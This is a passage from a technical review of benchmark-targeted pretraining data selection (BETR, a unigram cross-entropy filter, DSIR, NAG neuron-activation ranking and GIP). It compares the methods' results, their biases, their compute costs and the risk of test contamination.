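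Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that other sources never quite match the Noncore benchmarks, but the lead over DM Mathematics is only half a point, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that diverse benchmarks are a good target and that choosing among other sources by reputation is risky, although it doesn't show that benchmarks are better than every alternative.

### The order reverses on Noncore

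Next, the team tested the models on Noncore. These are the averages after training on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Selection method | DCLM-RefinedWeb: Core | DCLM-RefinedWeb: Noncore | Nemotron-CC: Core | Nemotron-CC: Noncore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC HQ | – | – | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR, Noncore targets | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
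| BETR, Core targets | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

The Core-targeted model has the best Core score on both pools, but its Noncore score is about two points below those of the Noncore-targeted model and DCLM-Baseline. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, its Noncore score is no better than the unfiltered model's.

Mizrahi and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. They argue that a high average on Core, which covers science, trivia, common sense and language, stops indicating a generally capable model when developers select the training data to raise that average.

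The results support treating this as a warning about choosing between datasets. A developer who compared these filters only on Core would pick the filter that does worse on Noncore. The gap is similar on both pools, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run.

### Did the model lose general ability?

On Nemotron-CC, targeting Core improved the model's wider ability, though less than the alternatives did. The Core-targeted model beat a model trained without selection by 3.5 points on Noncore, more than its 2.6-point lead on Core. The result on this pool therefore does not support the stronger claim that targeting Core damages wider ability.

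On DCLM-RefinedWeb the two models tie, but the Core-targeted model gained in some Noncore categories and lost in others. The next table shows the change in points for each category.

| Noncore category (number of benchmarks) | DCLM-RefinedWeb: against no selection | DCLM-RefinedWeb: against DCLM-Baseline | Nemotron-CC: against no selection | Nemotron-CC: against DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
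| Symbolic problem solving (15) | −1.7 | −2.6 | +2.8 | −3.2 |
| Reading comprehension (8) | +0.3 | −2.4 | +5.7 | −2.1 |
| Common sense (8) | +0.7 | −1.6 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| Language understanding (4) | +3.5 | −2.1 | +3.7 | −2.7 |
| World knowledge (4) | +1.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −1.5 |

On DCLM-RefinedWeb, symbolic problem solving is the only category where the Core-targeted model does worse than the model trained without selection. On the other 24 benchmarks, it gains about 1.1 points on average. The loss makes sense because a page of worked calculations isn't close to most Core questions, so it is unlikely to be selected. This can explain only part of the gap with DCLM-Baseline. Symbolic tasks account for about half of that gap on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 60% on Nemotron-CC, but the Core-targeted model also trails in nearly every other category.

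DCLM-Baseline also had an advantage, because Li and colleagues developed its filter while judging data curation methods on the same 53-task suite that Noncore comes from. The Noncore-targeted model had a more direct advantage, since its target set included the Noncore questions later used to test it. Mizrahi and colleagues expect this to matter little, because using test questions instead of training questions as Core targets changed the average by only 0.1 points. Still, of the three filters, only the Core-targeted one was developed without feedback from Noncore.

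The results therefore fit the simpler explanation that each filter does best on tasks that influenced its design. One comparison suggests that the breadth of the targets matters too. The model targeted at the 39 Noncore benchmarks matches DCLM-Baseline on the ten Core benchmarks, but the model targeted at Core doesn't match DCLM-Baseline on Noncore.

A fairer test would use benchmarks that had no role in developing any of the filters. Kim and colleagues came closer when they ran BETR with seven targets, mostly science and everyday common sense, and tested the models on four other benchmarks. They trained models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters on data from two pools, using three random seeds each time. Models trained on BETR's selections averaged 3.1 to 5.2 points lower on the four benchmarks than models trained on randomly selected text.

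Most of this loss came from LAMBADA, where the models scored 10 to 19 points lower. On the other three benchmarks, BETR stayed within 2.3 points of random text, so the four-benchmark average makes a large loss in one ability look like a general decline. Five of the seven targets in the single-target experiments are also in Core, and selecting for any one of them also lowered the LAMBADA score. A filter aimed at science questions and short descriptions probably discards much of the narrative text that would help with LAMBADA's book passages.

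Transfer can also work in only one direction. Kim and colleagues changed the targets of their word-frequency filter to LAMBADA, Social IQA and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. At 3.33 billion parameters, accuracy on the original seven benchmarks fell to about 1.7 points below that of a model trained on randomly selected text. Yet data selected for the original seven improved accuracy on the new three by 1.0 to 1.3 points, not much less than the 1.2 to 1.9 points gained by targeting them directly.

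### Different documents, similar scores

Mizrahi and colleagues compared the top 10% of DCLM-RefinedWeb according to three filters to test whether good filters pick the same pages, as they should if some web pages are better than others for every purpose.

| Pair of filters | Agreement on documents | Average scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| BETR with Noncore targets and DCLM-Baseline | 32% | Nearly equal on both suites |
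| BETR with Noncore targets and BETR with Core targets | 47% | 1.5 points apart on Core, 2.2 on Noncore |

The pair of filters whose selections overlapped less produced models with more similar average scores. All three filters agreed on 19% of the documents. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that there is no universal set of high-quality data and that overlap is a poor predictor of a model's abilities.

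The web's redundancy could explain the first pair. Thousands of pages explain photosynthesis, so two models can learn much the same thing from different pages. For the second pair, the documents that the two datasets don't share matter more. If one filter keeps household advice where the other keeps arithmetic exercises, the models will differ even though the rest of their training data is similar.

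Models with equal averages can also have different abilities. In the longer run on DCLM-RefinedWeb, the Noncore-targeted model scored 2.1 points lower than DCLM-Baseline on HellaSwag and 2.7 points higher on TriviaQA. Three filters are too few to establish how overlap and ability are related in general.

The filters agree far more than chance would predict. If agreement means the share of one selection that also appears in the others, two random 10% selections would agree on about 10% of their documents, and three on only 1%. The filters' rankings of the whole pool are also correlated, at 0.44 to 0.71. Much of this agreement may be about which pages to reject, since spam and shop listings are unlike almost any benchmark question.

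Selections made with looser filters would differ less, because two selections of 30% must overlap more than two of 10%. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that combining diverse targets with lighter filtering could therefore avoid much of the trade-off between specialised and general ability in large models. They have not tested this combination, since the BETR models they compared on Noncore all used the top 10%.

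## Matching word frequencies alone: the unigram cross-entropy filter

BETR needs an embedding model to find web pages that resemble benchmark questions. If the resemblance that matters is mostly vocabulary, counting words might work just as well. Chung and Kim (2026), working at NAVER Cloud and KAIST, tested this idea on whole web collections in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*. A later version of the paper, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, adds a filter that selects individual documents by their word frequencies. Kim and colleagues tested this filter against BETR in the comparisons mentioned earlier.

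### Cross-entropy between word frequencies

Let Q(w) be the share of a benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) the same share in a training collection. The unigram cross-entropy ("unigram" means a single word) is

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w) = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

The unigram cross-entropy is the loss on the benchmark text, in bits per word, of a model that predicts each word using only its frequency in the training collection. H(Q), the entropy of the benchmark's word frequencies, is fixed, so the choice of training data can change only the KL divergence.

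Suppose the only words were "algae" and "price". "Algae" makes up 75% of the benchmark but only 25% of the pool. Then

H(Q) = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits

H(Q, P) = 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.415 = 1.60 bits

and the divergence is the difference, 0.79 bits. Adding pages about algae to the pool would lower the cross-entropy, but never below 0.81.

### Ranking whole collections

Chung and Kim trained models from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and C4, using the same recipe each time. These are the results for two benchmarks with the largest model, which had 3.36 billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens:

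| Collection | ARC-Easy: cross-entropy (bits) | ARC-Easy: accuracy (%) | HellaSwag: cross-entropy (bits) | HellaSwag: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7 | 11.21 | 46.6 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2 | 11.06 | 48.5 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8 | 11.04 | 49.0 |

FineWeb-Edu has the lowest cross-entropy and the highest accuracy on ARC-Easy, and the order reverses on HellaSwag. On all ten benchmarks in the study, the lower a collection's cross-entropy, the higher the model's score. No single scale of data quality could match all ten rankings, because the best collection differs from one benchmark to another.

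Each collection contains about 99.9% of the benchmark text's words at least once, so vocabulary coverage can't explain the differences. The collections differ in how often the words occur. The amount of training text also affects accuracy, but cross-entropy doesn't capture it. When a 402-million-parameter model was trained on 26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of 8.5 billion, its ARC-Easy accuracy rose from 57.0% to 62.4% while the cross-entropy stayed at 11.19 bits. The measure can therefore rank only collections of similar size.

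Ten matches out of ten is weaker evidence than it may seem, because there were only three collections and they ranked in the same order on five of the benchmarks, all tests of science or school knowledge. On one of those five, MMLU, every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The collections also differ in much besides word frequency. Still, some other measures of overlap did worse. Kim and colleagues found that, on nine of the benchmarks, a version based on word pairs and the cosine similarity between word frequencies each gave the right order seven times. TF-IDF, a common weighting that emphasises rare words, gave it once.

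In an earlier study, *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested whether a model is more accurate on tasks that resemble its training data. They compared two pretraining datasets, the Pile and C4, with a range of benchmarks and found no correlation between similarity and accuracy outside multilingual datasets. This seems to contradict Chung and Kim's result, but Chung and Kim held the benchmark fixed and changed the training data.

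Unigram cross-entropy is unsuitable for comparing tasks because H(Q) varies by 1.86 bits across the benchmarks in the later version of the paper, while the collections differ by only a few tenths of a bit. For example, ARC-Challenge has much harder questions than ARC-Easy but a slightly lower cross-entropy under FineWeb-Edu.

### Scoring a document by removing it

Kim and colleagues score each document by how much the pool's cross-entropy would change if that document were removed. If removing a document raises the cross-entropy, the document was bringing the pool closer to the benchmarks. The filter keeps the documents whose removal would raise it most.

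If the pool in the two-word example has 100 words, 25 of them "algae", removing a document with four "algae" and one "price" leaves 21 "algae" in 95 words and raises the cross-entropy from 1.60 to 1.72 bits. Removing a document with five "price" instead leaves 25 in 95 and lowers the cross-entropy to 1.55 bits. The filter would therefore rank the first document higher.

The program never has to recount the pool. It makes one pass to count words and another to score documents, and needs no language model. For a document of n words in a much larger pool of T words, the change is approximately

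ΔH ≈ (n / (T ln 2)) × (r̄ − 1)

where r̄ is the average of Q(w)/P(w) over the document's words. DSIR uses the same ratio but adds up its logarithms, a difference that matters a great deal for long documents.

The filter scores each document against the full pool, so it doesn't check whether the selected documents together overuse a word. The match still improved as the filter became stricter, with the cross-entropy of the selected text falling at every step down to 5% kept, the smallest share the team measured.

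### How much accuracy a bit is worth

The filter's target was the combined text of seven benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, its predecessor SWAG, SciQ, OpenBookQA and PIQA. The team varied the share of data the filter kept and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy is the average over the seven benchmarks.

| Share of documents kept | DCLM: cross-entropy (bits) | DCLM: accuracy (%) | FineWeb-Edu: cross-entropy (bits) | FineWeb-Edu: accuracy (%) |
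|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.08 | 58.9 | 11.25 | 59.1 |
| 80% | 10.93 | 61.0 | 11.07 | 61.1 |
| 60% | 10.87 | 61.9 | 11.00 | 61.3 |
| 40% | 10.84 | 62.2 | 10.94 | 61.7 |
| 20% | 10.80 | 62.5 | 10.88 | 61.9 |

On DCLM, accuracy rises by about 14 points for every bit of cross-entropy removed. The cross-entropy range is only 0.27 bits, so the largest gain was 3.6 points. More than half of that gain came from discarding the worst-matching fifth of the documents.

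The rate varies between datasets. A straight line fitted to the FineWeb-Edu results gives about 8 points per bit. Datasets with the same cross-entropy can also produce models with different accuracy. The full DCLM pool and the top 80% of FineWeb-Edu are both at about 11.07 bits, but the models trained on them differ by more than two points.

Part of the reason is that the target weights each benchmark by its word count. HellaSwag and SWAG supply 84% of the words, while the two parts of ARC together supply less than 2%. A collection can therefore match ARC very well and still have a high overall cross-entropy, as FineWeb-Edu does.

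### Four selection methods compared

For the main comparison, the team trained models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters, again on 70 billion tokens. The word-frequency filter and random selection each kept 20% of the documents. DSIR and BETR used the same seven targets. The four benchmarks outside the target set were LAMBADA, CommonsenseQA, BoolQ and Social IQA. Each figure is an average over three training seeds.

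| Pool and model size | Benchmarks | Random | DSIR | BETR | Word-frequency filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 1.34B | Targeted | 58.85 | 59.85 | 62.96 | 62.49 |
| DCLM, 1.34B | Other | 46.57 | 43.79 | 41.35 | 46.22 |
| DCLM, 3.33B | Targeted | 62.95 | 63.01 | 65.53 | 66.26 |
| DCLM, 3.33B | Other | 48.75 | 46.23 | 43.65 | 49.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34B | Targeted | 59.12 | 60.15 | 60.63 | 61.85 |
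| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34B | Other | 42.60 | 41.14 | 39.49 | 43.40 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33B | Targeted | 62.80 | 62.77 | 63.19 | 64.64 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33B | Other | 44.85 | 43.39 | 41.07 | 45.61 |

The word-frequency filter has the highest targeted average in three of the four settings. BETR leads in the fourth, the smaller model on DCLM, by about as much as scores vary between seeds. The filter also beats random selection on all seven targets in every setting.

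The word-frequency filter's lead over BETR depends heavily on SWAG. With DCLM and the larger model, BETR scores 49.5% on SWAG, compared with 54.2% for random text and 56.5% for the word-frequency filter. Without SWAG, BETR has the higher average on DCLM at both sizes, by 1.7 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger, but the word-frequency filter still leads on FineWeb-Edu. BETR is usually better on ARC, perhaps because it is designed to weight benchmarks equally, while the word-frequency filter gives more influence to benchmarks with more text.

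On the other four benchmarks, the filter stays within a point of random selection. It raises the LAMBADA score by 2 to 4 points, whereas BETR lowers it substantially. SWAG and HellaSwag describe people doing things, so their vocabulary may lead the filter to keep narrative text. CommonsenseQA adds almost no information to these averages, because all the models score about 20% on its five-option questions, the same as guessing.

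The experiments also show that cross-entropy can't account for all of the gains. On DCLM, BETR's selection lowered cross-entropy by 0.09 bits compared with random text. At 14 points per bit, that reduction would give the smaller model about 1.3 points, but BETR gained 4.1. DSIR lowered cross-entropy by the same amount and gained 1.0.

A variant of the filter that scores three-word sequences lowered the unigram cross-entropy by 0.18 bits, compared with 0.27 bits for the unigram filter. But models trained on the two selections, in a single run each, both scored 62.39% on the targets.

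Matching word frequencies is an effective way to find useful pages, but not the only one. Its success doesn't show that models improve just by seeing the right words more often, because a page that often uses "algae", "fungi" and "symbiotic" probably also explains which organism feeds the other. Separating the effect of the words from the effect of the explanations would require training texts with the same word frequencies but different content.

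### DSIR's length bias

DSIR also matches word frequencies, so its poor results need an explanation. Length magnifies its log weights, as the earlier example of a duplicated page showed. In ordinary pool text, the average contribution of a word, ln(Q/P), is negative because it equals −KL(P ‖ Q). In the two-word example it is

0.25 × ln 3 + 0.75 × ln(1/3) ≈ −0.55

per word. A typical page of 100 words therefore has a log weight of about −55, and a typical page of 1,000 words about −550. The longer page has practically no chance of selection, although its mix of words is the same.

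The word-frequency filter avoids this because it averages the ratio itself. Over ordinary pool text, the average of Q/P is exactly 1:

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (1/3) = 1

A typical page then scores 0 whatever its length.

The effect on DSIR's selection was large. Kim and colleagues had to take about 300 million of DCLM's 630 million documents to get enough text for training. These held about 106 billion tokens, or roughly 350 per document, compared with about 1,230 per document in the random selection. Having to take nearly half of all documents greatly limited how selective DSIR could be about content.

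*LESS* (2024), which describes a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, had already reported that DSIR tended to prefer short texts. It attributes DSIR's weak results mainly to target sets that were too small to estimate n-gram frequencies reliably. In their original experiments, Xie and colleagues removed documents of fewer than 40 words before running DSIR.

To measure the effect of the bias, Kim and colleagues replaced DSIR's sum with an average and selected the top-scoring documents. On DCLM, this raised targeted accuracy from 59.9% to 62.9% for the smaller model and from 63.0% to 65.5% for the larger. On FineWeb-Edu, the gains were 0.8 and 1.5 points. The corrected version's targeted accuracy was within a point of the word-frequency filter's in all four settings and slightly higher in one. On the four other benchmarks, it remained 1.0 to 3.2 points behind.

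These runs used only one seed, and the switch from random sampling to taking the top scorers may have contributed to the result. Even so, many comparisons that ran standard DSIR on whole web pages have probably underestimated how well word counts can select data.

The word-frequency filter also has a length preference. Its score is proportional to document length n, so among pages that match better than average, longer ones rank higher. The documents it selected from DCLM had about 1,800 tokens each, almost 50% more than the random ones. Some of its advantage over random text could come from longer documents rather than better-matched vocabulary.

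### The 30-billion-parameter case

The largest experiment used an in-house model with 30 billion parameters, similar in design to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. The model's pretraining had two stages, a long run on general web text followed by a run on a mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and supervised examples. The team applied the filter to the web pages in the second stage and left the rest of the mixture unchanged.

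The filtered version trained on 200 billion tokens in the second stage, while the standard version trained on about 2 trillion. The filtered version scored 74.28% on MMLU, compared with 75.61% for the standard version. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, their scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

Kim and colleagues report no run on 200 billion tokens of the unfiltered mixture, so we can't tell whether selection is the reason that training on a tenth of the tokens lowered the score by only 1.3 points. The model had already learned a great deal in the first stage, and the second-stage mixture included code, mathematics and supervised data, none of which was filtered. If the last 1.8 trillion tokens added little, a short run on any sample of that mixture might have reached much the same score.

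The comparison also uses a single run of each version, with training settings chosen for the standard version. The tenfold saving applies only to the second stage, so the saving across all of pretraining is smaller.

### What the word counts include and miss

The target word counts come from every released split of the seven benchmarks, including the test questions. The filter uses only how often each word occurs, not the questions themselves or the correct answers, so this is a much weaker leak than training on test items. When the team rebuilt the counts from the training splits alone, the cross-entropy of the selected texts changed by at most 0.013 bits. They did not train new models using those counts, but a change this small is unlikely to affect accuracy much. They also checked separately for copied test questions.

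Kim and colleagues say that grammar, arithmetic and non-English tasks fall outside the measure's scope. The clearest result is for grammar, on BLiMP, which tests whether models can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones that differ only slightly. DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy on BLiMP, at 12.42 bits, but the model trained on it scored only 61.0%, compared with 80.5% for C4 and 80.9% for FineWeb-Edu. Many BLiMP questions depend on word order, which word frequencies don't capture.

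The other two failures are harder to interpret. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice arithmetic problems, the models scored 22% to 23%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. They showed so little ability that no property of the training data could have predicted the differences between their scores. On a multilingual version of PIQA, French had the lowest cross-entropy of the five languages but also the lowest accuracy, 46%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. That test compares different languages under one training collection, so Q changes along with the score, which breaks the rule that cross-entropy is comparable only within a benchmark.

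Kim and colleagues describe the filter as a way to study how word frequencies affect benchmark scores, not as a stand-alone selection method. The filter ignores word order, so shuffling the words of the botany teacher's lichen page would not change the score the filter gives it. A developer who used the filter alone could therefore select pages that have the right vocabulary in a meaningless order.

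## Matching the neurons a text activates: NAG ranking

Neuron-Activated Graph (NAG) ranking selects documents that activate many of the same neurons in a language model as the target examples do. A team from ByteDance and two American universities introduced it in April 2026 in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*. The method runs every document and every target example through an existing language model and records which neurons respond most strongly. Unlike word counts, these responses depend on the order of the words. NAG ranking doesn't require training a classifier or auxiliary model.

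### From neurons to a ranking

Each layer of a language model multiplies vectors by matrices of weights. If a layer receives the vector h and multiplies it by the matrix W, each column of W produces one number of the output. The team calls a column a neuron. Setting column wₖ to zero removes only the number h · wₖ from the output, so the neuron's impact is the size of that number:

Imp(k | h) = |h · wₖ|

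By default, the method uses one matrix per layer, the up-projection, which expands the layer's vector into a longer one. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 28 layers, each up-projection has 6,144 neurons. The method keeps the 20 with the highest impact in every layer, about 0.3%, so a text's profile is a set of 560 neurons. This profile is called a graph, but it lists only the neurons, without the strength of their responses or the connections between them.

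When every profile has K neurons in each of L layers, the similarity of two texts is the share of neurons they have in common:

Sim(c, c′) = |NAG(c) ∩ NAG(c′)| / (L · K)

A document's score is its average similarity to the examples in the target set B:

s(d) = (1/|B|) Σ Sim(d, b), summed over the examples b in B

In an invented model with two layers and three neurons kept in each, the profiles might look like this:

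| Text | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lichen question (target) | 2, 5, 9 | 1, 4, 7 |
| Evaporation question (target) | 2, 5, 8 | 1, 3, 7 |
| Page about lichens | 2, 5, 6 | 1, 4, 8 |
| Page about mortgages | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |

The lichen page shares four of its six neurons with the lichen question and three with the evaporation question, so its score is (4/6 + 3/6)/2 ≈ 0.58. The mortgage page shares two with each question and scores 0.33. All four texts activate neuron 2 in layer 1, so it raises both scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

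Averaging over examples amounts to comparing each document with one average profile. This may be a weakness, since BETR lost 2.7 points when it used one average vector per benchmark instead of separate examples. But it also makes the ranking very stable. With HellaSwag as the target, the top fifth of a million documents selected using 200 random examples had a 94% overlap with the top fifth selected using 10,000. A developer therefore needs few examples, but the ranking probably reflects what the examples have in common more than the facts in any one of them.

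### One target at a time

The team sampled 150 billion tokens from RefinedWeb, an English web collection, and used each method to select 30 billion of them. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on the selected text. For the single-target tests, they made a separate selection for each of six benchmarks and tested each model only on the benchmark its data was selected for. In XStoryCloze, the model has to choose the right ending to a short story, and in XWinograd it has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

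| Accuracy (%) | Random | FineWeb-Edu classifier | BETR, single targets | NAG, single targets | BETR, six selections merged | NAG, six selections merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 28.5 | 34.3 | 32.3 | 34.0 | 30.3 | 33.4 |
| HellaSwag | 51.6 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA | 15.6 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 22.3 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| MMLU | 30.2 | 32.8 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 31.5 |
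| XStoryCloze | 67.1 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| XWinograd | 76.5 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 79.9 |
| Average | 44.9 | 47.4 | 48.8 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 48.5 |

NAG's one-point lead over BETR with single targets is unlikely to be due to chance. In five runs on random text, scores on individual benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for an average over six separate models. Profiles from two other language models, Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM3 3B, gave similar averages of 49.6% and 49.9%.

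But NAG's lead varies by benchmark. It is largest on HellaSwag, which the team also used to choose the type and number of neurons. Without HellaSwag, the lead is 0.7 points. BETR is ahead on XStoryCloze and XWinograd. The comparison with FineWeb-Edu is also uneven, because it sets six specialist models against one general model.

The two targeted methods, NAG and BETR, seem to match more than vocabulary. The target examples for XWinograd were in languages other than English, while the pool and the test were in English. Both methods still raised the score by about four points, which they could hardly have done by matching the examples' words.

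The team also combined NAG with FineWeb-Edu's quality score by rescaling the two scores and adding them. The combination averaged 48.9% to 49.6%, depending on the model that supplied the profiles. This was better than the quality score alone but worse than NAG alone for all three models, so a developer would have done better on these benchmarks to leave the quality score out. The team still takes the improvement over the quality score as evidence that the two signals complement each other.

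The team also trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with HellaSwag as the only target. NAG raised accuracy from 63.0% to 71.4%, almost as large a gain as at 1.2 billion parameters. The team did not run BETR at the larger size.

### Six targets at once

A developer usually wants one model that does well on every target. To test selection for all six benchmarks at once, the team gave each a sixth of the budget, or about 5 billion tokens, and merged the selections without removing duplicates. NAG's average fell by 1.3 points from its single-target result, while BETR's fell by 4.4, to below random selection.

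This is a poor test of BETR, which normally ranks documents against all the benchmarks together and trains one classifier on the result. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, that procedure kept 6.3 points of the specialists' 9.0-point gain, though with larger models and other benchmarks. Merging separate selections wastes part of the budget, because a page that ranks highly for both ARC-Challenge and MMLU appears twice in the training text.

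Merging also requires each ranking to be reliable near the top, since each selection keeps only 3.3% of the pool. BETR's standard classifier learns to recognise the top tenth, not to order the documents within it. Tightening the HellaSwag selection from 20% of the pool to 5% raised NAG's accuracy from 60.5% to 62.3% but lowered BETR's by half a point. So NAG may well rank the best documents more accurately, at least for HellaSwag.

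The paper describes equal-share merging as a lower bound on what is possible with several targets. The result shows that NAG works better than BETR with crude merging, but a fair comparison would also include BETR's joint ranking on the same six benchmarks. Merged NAG and FineWeb-Edu each produce a single model, and NAG's lead in that comparison depends on which model the profiles come from. The lead is 1.1 points with Qwen3, but only 0.2 with Llama and 0.4 with SmolLM3.

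### Why does the ranking work?

The team credits NAG's advantage over embeddings to its use of signals from every layer. When they built profiles from the last layer alone, average accuracy fell from 49.8% to 45.7%, less than one percentage point above random selection.

This shows that NAG needs more than its last layer, but it doesn't explain BETR's lower score. A last-layer profile contains 20 neurons instead of 560, so it describes a text much more coarsely. Keeping 560 neurons from the last layer would have separated the effect of depth from that of detail. BETR also uses only last-layer information, yet it scored 48.8%, probably because its embedding model was trained to put texts with similar meanings close together.

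In another experiment, disabling 20 high-impact neurons per layer (0.12% of all the neurons in Qwen3-1.7B-Base) lowered the model's average accuracy on the six benchmarks from 60.6% to 37.1%. Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.2 points. The team concludes that NAG identifies a sparse "functional backbone". However, accuracy fell by at least 15 points on every benchmark, so these neurons seem to matter to the model in general rather than to one kind of task.

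A finer test disabled 28 neurons at a time. Disabling the 28 with the highest average impact lowered performance by only 0.3 points, so a large impact doesn't by itself make a neuron important. Disabling the 28 whose impact differed most between HellaSwag examples and random text lowered it by 17.8 points. The paper interprets these neurons as sensitive to the task, but TriviaQA fell the most, from 36.3% to 2.0%, while HellaSwag lost 14 points. These tests show what a trained model needs to answer questions, but not what a new model would learn from a document that activates the same neurons.

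The profiles distinguish between kinds of text. When the team grouped examples from ten datasets by profile, the groups matched the datasets almost perfectly, and two sets of maths problems lay close together. But the datasets also differ in layout, which alone could separate many of them. A lichen quiz without answers might activate much the same neurons as a benchmark question, so NAG could mix style with meaning, as the team argues embeddings do.

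Ma et al. (2025), in *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, point out that individual neurons can also mislead because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes unrelated texts look similar. They instead use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into more specific features, and compare texts by those features. They tested this method on selecting instruction-tuning data, and the NAG experiments don't include it.

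### The cost of reading the pool

The team reports average compute multipliers of 1.27 to 2.42 over the other selection methods, including random selection. These figures count only the compute used for training, not for selecting the data. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) argues that developers should budget for selection and training together when fine-tuning, and the same reasoning applies to NAG.

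Running a model with 1.7 billion parameters over all 150 billion tokens would take about 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, at about two operations per parameter for each token. That is 2.4 times the 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs needed to train the 1.2-billion-parameter model, so for a single training run, selection would use more compute than it saved.

The reported computing time is lower than this suggests, at 192 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Processing every token in that time would require about three-quarters of the chip's theoretical top speed, which is unusually high. The example command in the code that Wang, Tu and colleagues released as *NAG* reads only the first 120 tokens of each document, which may explain the short time. If the experiments used the same setting, the pass needed far less compute, but the profiles described only the openings of longer documents.

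Profiling the 24 trillion tokens of DCLM-RefinedWeb would take about 31,000 GPU-hours at the reported rate. BETR needs much less compute for one target because it runs its embedding model on a small sample and uses fastText for the rest. The gap narrows with many targets, because NAG reuses the same stored profiles, whereas BETR needs a new classifier and another fastText pass for each target. NAG also needs less compute with a smaller model. Profiles from Qwen3-0.6B-Base gave 59.9% on HellaSwag, 0.7 points less than those from the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

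### Choosing documents as a set: Greedy Information Projection

NAG and BETR score each document separately, so neither avoids redundant selections. Greedy Information Projection (GIP), which Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe in *Aligning the Query Space*, lowers the score of a text once it has selected something similar. For pretraining, it groups the embeddings of the target texts into eight clusters and scores each candidate by its similarity to the nearest cluster centre. It takes the highest-scoring candidate s, then updates the score m of every remaining candidate i:

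mᵢ ← mᵢ − (fᵢ · fₛ) mₛ

where f is a text's embedding, scaled to length 1. Suppose two lichen pages score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.95, while an evaporation page scores 0.60 and has a similarity of 0.20 to the first lichen page. After GIP selects the first page, the other lichen page drops to 0.88 − 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.03 and the evaporation page to 0.42. GIP takes the evaporation page next, whereas an ordinary ranking would take the second lichen page.

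Dong and colleagues compared GIP with DSIR on text from DCLM-Baseline, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages as the target for both. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, none of which supplied target examples.

| Model size and training tokens | Random (%) | DSIR (%) | GIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411M, 0.8 billion | 34.5 | 35.1 | 36.1 |
| 411M, 1.6 billion (average of three runs) | 37.6 | 37.9 | 39.0 |
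| 1B, 4.1 billion | – | 42.7 | 42.9 |

GIP leads DSIR by about a point with the smaller model, and almost half of the lead at 1.6 billion tokens comes from SciQ. The 0.2-point lead in the largest test comes from one run of each method and is too small to mean much, since a single DSIR run at 1.6 billion tokens scored 0.9 points above the three-run average.

DSIR barely beat random selection here, which fits the BETR experiments, where Wikipedia was also a poor target. Length bias can't explain DSIR's result, since all the passages had the same length. But GIP differs from DSIR both in comparing embeddings instead of word counts and in avoiding redundancy. Dong and colleagues don't report a pretraining run of GIP without the score update, which would show how much the update contributes.

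Avoiding redundancy also takes a lot of computation in a large pool. GIP compares every selected text with all the remaining candidates, so doubling both the pool and the selection quadruples the number of comparisons. To speed this up, the team split the pool across eight GPUs and ran the selection separately on each. Two nearly identical pages on different GPUs could then both end up in the training set.

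## Contamination, and what a gain on a targeted benchmark measures

Suppose a developer selects training data with ARC-Easy as the target, and the model gets the lichen question right. The training data may have contained that exact question, or a paraphrase of it. It may have contained so many quizzes that the model handles their phrasing and layout better. Or the model may have learned enough about symbiosis to do well on other biology tests too. Developers mostly hope for this wider ability, but the accuracy score is the same in all four cases.

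### Copied test questions

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports two checks on BETR, both with models of about 7 billion parameters. In one, the team used test questions as targets instead of the usual training questions. This version scored 62.4%, and the usual version scored 62.3%. The gap should have been much larger if BETR worked by finding pages that contain test questions.

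BETR's fastText classifier probably explains the tie. The classifier learns which words are common on pages close to the targets, and a benchmark's training and test questions lead to nearly the same words. The check therefore shows that BETR gains little from knowing the individual test questions, but the selected text could still contain copies of them.

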